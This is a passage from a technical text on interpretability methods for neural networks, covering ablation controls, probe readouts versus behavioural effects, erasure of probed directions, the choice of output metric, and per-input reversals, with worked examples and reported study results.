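If the whole effect passed through the four heads, freezing them would prevent all the damage and M would be 1. On the dustiest fifth of galaxies, where Head 3 matters most, M was 0.030, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.064. For four control heads, M was −0.041, with an interval from −0.051 to −0.032, so freezing them made the damage about 4 per cent worse.

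Without the controls, 0.030 could pass for a small mediated effect, or for none. But freezing heads that were not suspected of mediating anything also shifts M by a few hundredths, so a value of this size is weak evidence by itself. Taking the controls as the baseline gives a contrast of

0.030 − (−0.041) = 0.071,

which is more than twice the raw figure but still only 7 per cent of Head 3's effect. Either way, these four heads are not its main route.

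The baseline is uncertain because it comes from a single set of control heads and the intervals reflect only variation between galaxies. Zhang and colleagues also chose control heads whose predicted effects were among the smallest in their blocks, so the controls are not a random sample. The tests do not rule out that Head 3 acts through MLPs, through many weak connections at once, or directly through the residual stream.

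## Effects on what a probe reads and effects on behaviour

In the astronomy model, zeroing Head 3 changed the outputs of later heads much more than it changed the prediction. Similarly, an ablation may change the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, but barely change the network's answers, or the reverse.

To train a probe, a researcher records the activations of one layer on many labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, and fits a classifier that predicts the label. A linear probe turns a vector of activations h into a score,

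s(h) = w · h + b,

and predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and the network itself does not change. The probe can then serve as an intermediate readout. The researcher ablates a component, runs the network as far as the probe's layer, and compares the new scores with the old ones. The effect is the change in the probe's score or accuracy, and control sets provide the baseline as usual.

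A probe can read a property that nothing later in the network depends on, because it can compute the property from other information in the layer. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to read a string of brackets and report how many were still open. This number is the count of opening brackets so far minus the count of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any layer that represents both counts, even if the network has not done the subtraction.

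Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a network depends on what a probe reads. The method removes a property from a layer, direction by direction, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property.

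### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

Tiwari and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and studied layer 20 at the last position before the answer. A linear probe for truth separated true from false statements there almost perfectly. They split the layer's activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, where feature i has activation a_i and direction d_i, and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used |w · d_i|, which measures how closely d_i aligns with the probe's direction w. The other used the average gradient of the model's margin between "True" and "False" with respect to a_i, which measures how much a small change in a_i would affect the answer.

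The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed features that ranked high in both (shared), only in the probe's ranking (probe-only), or features chosen at random. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Probe-only sets of equal size flipped 6 per cent, and random sets flipped 1 per cent. However, removing probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing shared ones, with relative shifts of 0.24 and 0.05.

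The large shift in the probe's reading follows mostly from how the features were selected. The ablation and the probe act on the same layer, so no computation takes place between them. Removing a set S changes the score by exactly

s(intact) − s(S ablated) = Σ_{i in S} a_i (w · d_i).

Active features with a large |w · d_i| must change the score unless positive and negative terms cancel. The shared features are also less aligned with the probe. The two rankings share 12 features in their top 100 and 22 in their top 200, so a shared set of 16 must include some ranked below 100th. The small effect of probe-only features on the answers is more informative.

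Further comparisons, each with 16 features, complicate the picture:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features in the first row had the largest effect on both readouts. Tiwari and colleagues found them by training a sparse set of weights to reproduce the probe's score. This method takes into account how active each feature is as well as its alignment, but uses no information about the model's answers. Removing the probe's whole direction from the residual stream also flipped 18.1 per cent of the answers, so what moves the probe can also affect behaviour. However, alignment alone is a poor guide to which features affect the answers.

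Removing the shared features flipped more answers than removing the most aligned ones, although it took away less of the residual stream's norm (5.7 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent). The amount of signal removed therefore does not explain the difference. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set does well because it keeps only features that are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activity.

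Random features are a weak control because most of them were probably inactive, and removing them barely changed the model's output distribution. Probe-only features are a better control, and shared features differ less from them. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent.

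The effect also does not grow steadily with the number of features removed. Removing the top 96 shared features flipped 31 per cent of the answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10 per cent. The lowest-ranked features pushed the margin the other way and cancelled part of the effect.

### Random neurons that carry the diagnosis

The same control can lead to opposite conclusions at two readouts. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, a study of audio-language models, which take recorded speech as well as text. The models received a recording of a person describing a kitchen scene, a transcript of it, or both, and had to say whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. Five of the eight models tested were reliable enough for further study.

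Zhao and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that were active more often for one group of speakers than for the other. For each model and type of input, they selected the 0.5 per cent of neurons that most favoured healthy speakers and the 0.5 per cent that most favoured impaired speakers. They zeroed each of these 24 sets in turn and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

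Seven of the 24 sets, from three models, had significantly larger effects than the random sets, always in the expected direction. The four sets with the largest effects moved the log-odds of the two answers by 1.6 to 2.6, while their random sets moved them by at most 0.17 on average. In Kimi-Audio, removing one of these four sets reversed the answer for 88 per cent of the healthy speakers whom the intact model had classified correctly, compared with 16 per cent when random sets were removed.

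For the eight sets with the largest effects, Zhao and colleagues also drew controls matched on how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Six of the eight passed this test too, including the four strongest. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with random sets because the effects of activity-matched sets varied more, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.95 in log-odds for the six that passed. Their p-values before correction ranged from 0.013 to 0.035 and came from a t-test that assumes normally distributed control effects. Counting the controls with effects at least as large could not have given a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. One of the two failures, in Qwen3-Omni-30B, shows that removing neurons matched only on activity can have a large effect. Removing the selected neurons moved the log-odds by −0.83, while removing equally active ones moved them by +1.60 on average.

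Zhao and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict the diagnosis from the intact models' neuron activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen impaired speaker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classifiers trained on the selected neurons scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on new speakers, well above the models' own answers, which scored between 0.67 and 0.84. Classifiers trained on the matched random neurons did about as well as those trained on the selected neurons, and so did classifiers trained on all the neurons. Without these controls, a researcher might conclude that the selected neurons in particular hold the diagnosis.

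A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the transcripts reached 0.91. Any group of neurons that represents the speaker's words well enough should therefore support a good classifier.

### Why the same control gives opposite verdicts

A trained classifier can combine many weak signals, so its accuracy soon stops depending on which neurons it receives. Suppose that each neuron's average activation differs between the two groups by d standard deviations, and that the neurons' noise is normal and independent. A classifier that adds up k such neurons, with the right sign for each, has

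AUC = Φ(d √(k/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let d be 0.6 for selected neurons and 0.3 for random ones. With 8 neurons, the AUCs are 0.88 and 0.73. With 128 neurons, they are about 1.00 and 0.99, although each selected neuron is still twice as informative as each random one. Real neurons share much of their noise, so their AUC rises more slowly and levels off below 1.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they limited the number of neurons. With 8 neurons, classifiers trained on the top-ranked ones averaged an AUC 0.118 higher than those trained on random ones. The difference fell to 0.041 with 32 neurons and had largely disappeared by 128 to 512. No comparison at a single size remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the evidence that small selected sets have an advantage is only suggestive.

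Ablation combines the neurons differently from the classifier because the later layers have fixed weights. If removing one neuron changes the log-odds by a small amount, and these changes roughly add up, the effects of random neurons will mostly cancel. Suppose the effects of single neurons have a standard deviation of 0.01. Removing 1,000 random neurons with no overall tendency would typically move the log-odds by about 0.3 in either direction. If 1,000 selected neurons have the same spread but an average effect of 0.002 in one direction, removing them would move the log-odds by about 2. A slight shared tendency can therefore produce a large ablation effect. The classifier can use random neurons that favour different answers because it gives each one its own sign and weight.

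The two readouts also measure different things. Adding the same amount to every speaker's log-odds can reverse many answers, but it leaves the order of the speakers, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. For the four strongest sets, a single constant accounted for 61 to 91 per cent of the mean squared change in log-odds. Ablating two of these sets left the AUC of the model's own answers almost unchanged, and ablating the other two lowered it by 0.04 and 0.06. The selected neurons thus mainly affect how readily the model answers "impaired", and have much less effect on how well it tells the speakers apart. This smaller effect is not very unusual, which agrees with the classifier result.

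Ablations at limited positions support the same conclusion. For three of the four strongest sets, ablating the neurons only at the question and answer options that followed the speaker's description produced 48 to 61 per cent of the log-odds shift from ablating them at every position before the final one. However, this share fell when Zhao and colleagues labelled the options with numbers instead of letters.

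The classifiers used activations from intact networks, so their success does not show that random neurons would still carry the diagnosis after the selected neurons were removed. Some random neurons are in later layers and may depend on the selected ones. Testing this would require ablating the selected set and training new classifiers on the remaining activations.

### Removing a direction without removing the information

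Jiang carried out this kind of test for a common form of ablation, in which researchers remove the direction that a probe uses. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ.

Researchers often take a large drop in task accuracy after an ablation as evidence that the network needs the ablated property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the property from the layer. Jiang checked this by training a new probe on the ablated activations, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy almost every time. In one network, both the old and the new probe were 100 per cent accurate.

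Suppose, for example, that a layer stores the same value y in two coordinates, h = (y, y), and that the probe uses the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The network also fails if its later layers use the first coordinate, but its performance does not change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the layer still contains y.

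To remove the property more fully, Jiang used the erasure method behind amnesic probing, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe and remove its direction from the recorded activations.
2. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance or the number of directions reaches a set limit.
3. Remove all the collected directions at once in the running network and measure the drop in task accuracy.
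4. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the drops.

The fuller erasure reversed the conclusion for two pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and the state-space model Mamba-130M. Jiang fine-tuned both on a parity task, in which the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd. Here a drop of 100 per cent means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

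| Model | Largest drop from one direction, any layer | Directions in the fuller erasure (of 768) | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Drop from the fuller erasure | Drop from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.6% | 140 | 53.8% | 71% | 2.4% |
| Mamba-130M | 0.2% | 255 | 63.5% | 89% | 1.3% |

Removing only one direction would have suggested that Mamba hardly depends on the parity information. The averages for the fuller erasure come from four fine-tuned copies of each model, and results vary widely between copies, with a standard deviation of 35 points for Pythia. The erasure was also incomplete in four of the eight copies, where new probes still scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

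In smaller networks trained from scratch on parity and on a task about reordering three objects, fuller erasure reduced performance by between 78 and 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Erasing random directions reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. The reversal is less clear in these networks because Jiang's results for single directions disagree with each other. On parity, the drops are below 5 per cent in one analysis, but 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer in another.

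The amount of signal removed is unlikely to explain the damage. On average, removing k random directions from a space of n dimensions removes a fraction k/n of a vector's squared length. For the small transformer on parity, k was 96 and n was 128, so the random control removed about three quarters of the squared length, yet performance fell by only 0.1 per cent. However, a random subspace is a weak control because it rarely contains the whole of any useful direction, so removing it weakens the parity signal without making it unreadable.

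The large drops on parity are also less surprising because most of these erasures took place in or near the last layer, where the probe read the answer the network had to give. After the last layer, only a normalisation and a linear output layer remain, so if no linear probe can find the answer there, the output layer will usually fail too. Since the network cannot do without its answer at that stage, the near-zero result for single directions is stronger evidence that ablating one direction is a poor test of necessity.

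The bracket task is more informative about later computation because Jiang could erase the count in the first of the transformer's four layers. Removing 32 of the probe's directions there reduced performance by 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random directions. Jiang used 32 because removing 100 of the 128 directions reduced performance by 59 per cent even when they were random, compared with 93 per cent for the probe's directions.

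A property may survive in another form even when no linear probe can read it. After Jiang removed 23 directions in one small Mamba network, the accuracy of new probes on parity fell to 51 per cent, but the network solved the task as well as before. Because the erasure was in the last layer, the answer probably survived in a nonlinear form that the final normalisation made available to the output layer.

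### Probes whose input has shifted

A probe trained before an ablation may fail afterwards only because its input has changed, even though the information is still there. Suppose the probe's scores cluster around +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and an ablation subtracts 2 from every score. The clusters move to −1 and −3, so the probe classifies every statement as false and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The two clusters are as far apart as before, and moving the threshold to −2 would restore the accuracy. AUC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

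AUC does not help if the ablation removes the direction that the probe reads. The term w · h′ is then zero for every input, so the old probe always gives the same score and must fail, whatever information remains elsewhere. The solution is to train a new probe on ablated activations and test both probes on inputs that neither has seen.

| Probe trained before the ablation | Probe trained after it | What the results support |
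|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The information is still there, in a form the old probe can read |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information is still there, but the old probe can't read it |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or probes of this type can't read it |
| Succeeds | Fails | The new probe probably had too little data or trained badly |

The researcher should also train new probes after ablating control sets, since any large ablation may lower their accuracy somewhat. Jiang's results justify the objection for ablations that remove a single direction, because new probes recovered almost completely. The objection also limits what Tiwari and colleagues can conclude from their probe readout. They measured how far the score moved, and a shift of 0.24 could mean that true and false statements became harder to separate or that all the scores moved together.

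But the old probe's failure may be more than an artefact, because the network's later layers have fixed weights too. If an ablation moves a layer's activations into a form that the old probe can't read, the later layers may not be able to read them either. In Jiang's bracket task, removing one direction substantially reduced the small networks' accuracy, even though a new probe could still read the count perfectly. Because the new probe is trained on the changed activations, its success shows only that the information is still present. To find out whether the network can still use that information, researchers have to measure the network's output.

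### The layer at which the effect is read

An ablation's effect on an internal readout can depend on the layer where the readout is taken. *Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of ambiguous words in Pythia models, is an example. For each pair of sentences, such as one with "marinated lamb" and one with "friendly lamb", it calculated the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word. It then used these distances in a regression to predict people's ratings of how related the two meanings were, with R² as the readout. Because the study repeated the regression for each ablated model, a uniform change in the distances would not lower R². This deals with the simplest form of the shifted-input objection.

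In the 410-million-parameter model, the study disabled the attention patterns of six selected heads in layers 1 to 6, and did the same to less promising heads from the same layers. Averaged over the model's layers, disabling the selected heads lowered R² by 0.001 more than disabling the others (p = 0.001). This difference was clearest in the first twelve layers and had disappeared by the last ones. It was not detectable at layer 24, where the intact model's R² was highest at 0.524.

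The average across layers suggests that the selected heads help very slightly to separate the meanings in early layers. Even if the whole difference came from half of the layers, it would be only about 0.002 there. The result at layer 24, the best layer, suggests that the model's best representation of the meanings depends no more on these heads than on the others. Overlap between the heads' functions or self-repair in later layers could explain this. In the 14-million-parameter model, the selected heads and the best readout were both in layer 3, so little could make up for the loss before the measurement. The difference there was 0.03, and the intact R² was 0.15.

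Ablation may do the most damage in a different layer from the one where a probe is most accurate. In Jiang's fine-tuned Mamba-130M, the probe for the bracket count was most accurate in the last layer, at 99.0 per cent, but removing its direction there lowered performance by only 0.7 per cent. Four layers earlier, removing the direction of that layer's own probe lowered performance by 46 per cent. Pythia-160M showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a drop of 19 per cent in the last layer and 30 per cent four layers earlier. The drops varied so much between fine-tuned copies that the exact layer of greatest damage is uncertain, particularly in Pythia.

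## Accuracy, log-probability and margin as output measures

A researcher measuring an ablation's effect at the network's output has to choose a score, and an ablation can change one score without changing another. The usual scores are all computed from the logits, so they give different results only because they use the logits differently.

### Four measures from the same logits

Let z_t be the logit of token t and y the correct next token. The softmax gives each token the probability p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where k runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers commonly use four measures:

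- Accuracy, or top-1 accuracy, is the share of inputs on which y has the highest logit.
- The log-probability of the correct answer is log p_y. If the answer has several tokens, researchers add up their log-probabilities.
- The logit difference, or margin, is z_y − z_w, where w is a wrong answer chosen in advance. It equals log(p_y / p_w), because the softmax's denominator cancels.
- Per-token loss is −log p averaged over all the tokens of a text, and perplexity is its exponential.

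Suppose a model is completing "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to" and only four tokens are possible. The table gives their logits in the intact model and after three ablations.

| State | Mary | John | the | a | Top token | Log-probability of Mary | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | Mary | −0.83 | 3 |
| Ablation A | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | Mary | −0.96 | 1 |
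| Ablation B | 2 | −1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | the | −1.48 | 3 |
| Ablation C | 3 | 0 | 3.1 | 1 | the | −0.83 | 3 |

Ablation A raises the probability of the wrong name, which cuts the margin by two thirds but barely changes the log-probability and leaves the answer correct. Ablation B lowers the log-probability of both names equally, so the model now answers "the" although the margin has not changed. Ablation C shifts probability from one wrong token to another, which makes the model's answer wrong without changing the log-probability or the margin.

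Accuracy depends only on the sign of the correct token's lead, meaning its logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The lead is 0.3 in the intact model, so a small change can make this answer wrong. If the lead were 5, none of the three ablations would change the answer.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy cannot fall below zero or rise above 100 per cent, and GPT-2 small was at or near these limits in Huang's tests. The intact model solved none of 200 additions and 199 of 200 copying examples. The average log-probability of the correct answer was −7.44 nats on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying, so it could still fall on both tasks. When Huang ablated the selected heads, it fell by about 0.27 nats on arithmetic and 0.41 on copying.

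On copying, the typical probability of the correct word therefore fell from about 0.44 to 0.29. A word with a probability of 0.29 can still be the model's first choice if the remaining probability is spread over many other words, so accuracy might have missed much of this effect. Huang does not report the accuracies after ablation that would show whether it did. DistilGPT2 copied correctly only 90.0 per cent of the time, so the ceiling is not a general feature of the task.

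Using accuracy as the readout would have undermined Huang's test of task specificity, because arithmetic accuracy was at floor and no ablation could have lowered it. The difference between the tasks would have equaled the effect on copying, both for the selected heads and for almost any control set. Heads that damaged both tasks would therefore have appeared specific to copying, and the test would only have repeated the test of component specificity.

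Log-probability has a ceiling too, because it cannot exceed zero. If only two answers have any appreciable probability and m is the margin between them,

log p_y = −log(1 + e^(−m)).

An ablation that lowers the margin m from 8 to 4 reduces the log-probability of the correct answer by less than 0.02 nats, while one that lowers m from 0 to −4 reduces it by 3.3 nats. The margin is therefore more sensitive than log-probability when a model gives its answers probabilities close to 1.

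The floor for accuracy can depend on the replacement value, and it can be lower than the level expected from guessing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports an example in which Pythia-2.8B names an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at roughly 33 per cent, as expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to zero, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so led the model to a wrong answer.

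### Choosing the winner and setting its margin

Xu found that ablating five S-Inhibition heads in OLMoE 1B-7B greatly reduced the margin on the indirect-object task but barely changed accuracy. These heads attend to the subject's name (John in the example). Top-1 accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, while the average logit difference between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The model's typical odds in favor of the correct name therefore fell from about 52 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1.

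OLMo 1B behaved similarly on the greater-than task, where the margin is the average logit of the numbers above the starting year minus the average logit of those below it. Ablating the selected heads reduced the margin by 1.98, from about 5.0, but reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, from 99.6 per cent.

Xu concludes that OLMoE has one component that determines the winner and another that determines how far it wins by. The name-mover heads would be the first, since ablating them lowered accuracy by 18 points, and the S-Inhibition heads the second. The results can also be explained without such a division of labour. An ablation turns a correct answer into a wrong one only if it reduces the lead by more than the lead's original size, so

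share of answers lost = share of inputs with 0 < lead_i ≤ fall in lead_i.

If the margin is 4 on every input, ablating a set of heads that lowers it by 3 leaves every answer correct, while ablating a set that lowers it by 4.5 makes every answer wrong. The two sets could still serve the same function and differ slightly in the size of their effect. Whether a head seems to affect only the margin also depends on the test inputs, because the same ablation would reduce accuracy on harder prompts with smaller margins.

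Xu's two measures also compare the correct name with different tokens. The margin compares it with the subject's name, whereas accuracy requires it to beat every other token in the vocabulary. Before any ablation, OLMoE scored the correct name above the subject's name on 99.6 per cent of prompts, but its top-1 accuracy was only 58.6 per cent. On the other 41 per cent, the top token was usually a function word or punctuation mark. Xu writes that the correct name stays on top for nearly every prompt after the ablation. This cannot be true of top-1 accuracy, because the correct name was the top token on far fewer prompts even before the ablation.

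The choice between the two names may therefore have changed more than accuracy suggests. If the intact margins are normally distributed with a mean of 3.95 and 99.6 per cent of them are positive, their standard deviation is about 1.5. Lowering every margin by 3 would then put the subject's name ahead of the correct name on about a quarter of prompts. On many of these, a function word could already have been the top prediction, so top-1 accuracy would miss the change. Counting how often the correct name still ranks above the subject's name after the ablation would test this directly.

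The effect on the margin also lacks a baseline, because for this task Xu summarises only how ablating the ten random sets affected accuracy. Those ablations lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, so they may have narrowed the margin too.

### Two measures of in-context learning

The choice of measure can even determine which type of head appears to matter. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how language models learn a task from their prompt without any change to their weights. Earlier researchers had credited this ability to two types of attention head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the prompt's examples illustrate.

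Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters an induction score and a function-vector score. The induction score is the attention that a head gives to the right earlier token when a random sequence of 50 tokens appears twice. For the function-vector score, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much this replacement helped the model give the correct answer.

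They then applied mean ablation to between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads and compared two readouts. Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers after ten worked examples, over 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. Token-loss difference uses ordinary text instead:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token.

This measure is larger when the model benefits more from the additional context. Olsson and colleagues (2022) used it, with the opposite sign, to link induction heads to in-context learning.

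In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vectors, and in the other five the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are correlated, and the typical function-vector head is at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, sparing any head in the top 2 per cent for function vectors when they ablated induction heads, and doing the reverse when they ablated function-vector heads.

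| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, without exclusion | Falls more than with random heads | – |
| Function-vector heads, without exclusion | Falls further, especially in larger models | – |
| Induction heads, with exclusion | About the same as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect than function-vector heads in models of 345 million parameters or more |
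| Function-vector heads, with exclusion | Still falls substantially | Smaller effect than induction heads, though the gap narrows with size |

Induction heads appear more important than the other type of head when measured by token-loss difference alone, but less important when measured by few-shot accuracy alone. The results also depend on model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either type had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, and in the smallest models, ablating either type affected token-loss difference no more than ablating random heads did.

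The exclusion rule is incomplete. In Pythia 6.9B, it exempts about 20 of the 1,024 heads from ablation, while the largest ablation removes about 200, so some of the ablated induction heads probably have fairly high function-vector scores. This should make induction heads look more important for few-shot accuracy than they are, yet ablating them still reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. The result for induction heads is therefore fairly secure.

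The result for function-vector heads is harder to interpret because the score used to select them measures their effect on few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and tested them on others, so no head was chosen for its effect on the test tasks. But function-vector heads still have an advantage because their selection score closely resembles the readout, while the induction score only measures where a head attends.

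The two readouts also use different inputs, few-shot prompts for one and ordinary text for the other, so comparing them changes both the input and the measure (accuracy or loss). Measuring the log-probability of the correct answers on the few-shot prompts would separate the two factors. Token-loss difference can also miss general damage. If an ablation raises the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 3.6 at the 500th, the difference stays at 0.4.

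### Earlier comparisons and what followed

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared output measures for activation patching, a method closely related to ablation. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one component's output from a clean prompt, and recorded how much of the original behaviour returned. They counted an attention head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

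On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has two negative name-mover heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Restoring either one should make the corrupted run worse. But the correct name's probability in that run already averaged only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and detection required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the prompt, the probability started at 0.0005, and they could detect both heads with logit difference but neither with probability. Ordinary ablation has the same problem at the other end of the scale, because removing a harmful head can't much raise a probability that is already close to 1.

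The choice of measure also affected where factual recall seemed to take place in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different tokens and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference.

They recommend logit difference in general, partly because it ignores heads that raise every name equally. That is an advantage if the question is how the model chooses between the names. It is a drawback if the question is why the model produces a name at all, as ablation B illustrates. They also consider Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence a reasonable choice. It compares the whole output distribution p of the intact model with the distribution q after the intervention:

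KL = Σ_t p_t log(p_t / q_t).

One way to test a circuit, a set of components thought to perform a task together, is to ablate everything outside it and calculate how much of the intact model's logit difference remains. For the best-known circuit for the indirect-object task, the original figure was 87 per cent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found substantially higher values after changing only the order of two steps, calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages, instead of averaging the logit differences first.

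Suppose the intact margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the margins before dividing gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average to 288 per cent. A single prompt with an intact margin near zero can dominate the average of the percentages, and some prompts in the study had percentages in the tens of thousands.

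Later studies have mostly kept these measures while finding further problems with them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference when the correct and incorrect answers are single tokens and probability difference otherwise, which it describes as the convention. It leaves KL divergence out of its main results because rounding turned some very small probabilities into zeros, which made the divergence infinite. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports several measures, including KL divergence, the probability of the correct token, and how often that token is among the model's top one, five or ten predictions.

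Very small effects on a continuous measure can be numerical errors. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) checked the KL scores that a standard library gives for ablating single connections in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task at ordinary 32-bit precision, 19.3 per cent of the scores were either negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence, or wrong by more than 10 per cent. The 1,000 highest-scoring connections were still identified correctly, so the errors matter mainly for claims about weak effects.

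Changing the measure does not solve every problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference on the same pairs of circuits and found some pairs that all three measures ranked in the wrong order. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that a high average margin can hide a failure to explain the model's mistakes. When everything outside the indirect-object circuit was mean-ablated, the circuit kept 95.6 per cent of the normalised logit difference. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. Errors are rare on this task, so they have little influence on the average.

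One possible explanation is that the model makes its errors by narrow margins, so any disturbance could reverse them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. For one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, this matching lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0 to 46.7 per cent, below the 54.9 per cent agreement on errors. On the indirect-object task, however, the circuits still did worse on errors after matching, so narrow margins do not fully explain the difference there.

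### Sensitivity and practical effect

The main argument for continuous measures is that they register effects too small to change an answer. This is especially useful when researchers ablate one component at a time, since ablating a single head rarely changes many answers. With 200 prompts, the smallest change in accuracy is half a point, and a change of one or two points could easily be chance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes such exploratory work from confirmatory experiments, which intervene on many components at once to check whether a proposed circuit accounts for the task. Task scores such as accuracy are better suited to confirmatory experiments, where a correct hypothesis often predicts that the model will succeed or fail.

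Continuous measures can register changes that never affect an answer, which is the argument against relying on them alone. Huang's effect of 0.27 nats on arithmetic lowers the typical probability of the correct sum from about 0.0006 to 0.00045, and the model gets the sum wrong either way. The change is still evidence that the heads affect the computation, which is all Huang needed for the test of task specificity, but calling it a loss of arithmetic ability would be misleading.

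The practical effect of a graded change also depends on how the model generates text. If it samples from its probabilities instead of always picking the most likely token, lowering a correct answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the error rate from 10 to 40 per cent. Small changes also accumulate over long answers. When a solution requires 100 correct tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.999, sampling produces it about 90 per cent of the time. If an ablation lowers each probability to 0.99, the figure drops to 37 per cent, although the loss per token rises by only 0.009 nats.

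For tasks with single-token answers, researchers can avoid much of the trade-off by recording the correct token's margin over the highest-scoring other token on every input. The sign of the margin gives the accuracy, and its size indicates how close each answer is to changing. In long written answers, an early change can alter all the text that follows, so researchers also have to score the finished answers.

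## Opposite effects on individual inputs

Gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others in an average, so researchers also need to look at the effect on each input. A moderate average can come from a moderate effect on every input or from large effects in opposite directions.

### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal of the effect occurs when ablating the selected set harms some inputs and helps others. A reversal of the contrast occurs when ablating the selected set does more harm than ablating the control sets on some inputs and less on others. A reversal between readouts occurs when the ablation seems to help or harm the same input depending on which quantity, token position or candidate answer the researcher looks at.

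The effect can reverse without the contrast, and the contrast without the effect, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Input | Effect of the selected set | Average effect of control sets | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Ablating the selected set harms performance on input A and improves it on input B. Ablating the controls produces the same difference between A and B, so the reversal isn't specific to the selected set. On inputs C and D, ablating the selected set has equal effects, but it does more damage than the controls on C and less on D. A researcher who looked only at the selected set would see the reversal between A and B but miss the one between C and D, which is specific to that set.

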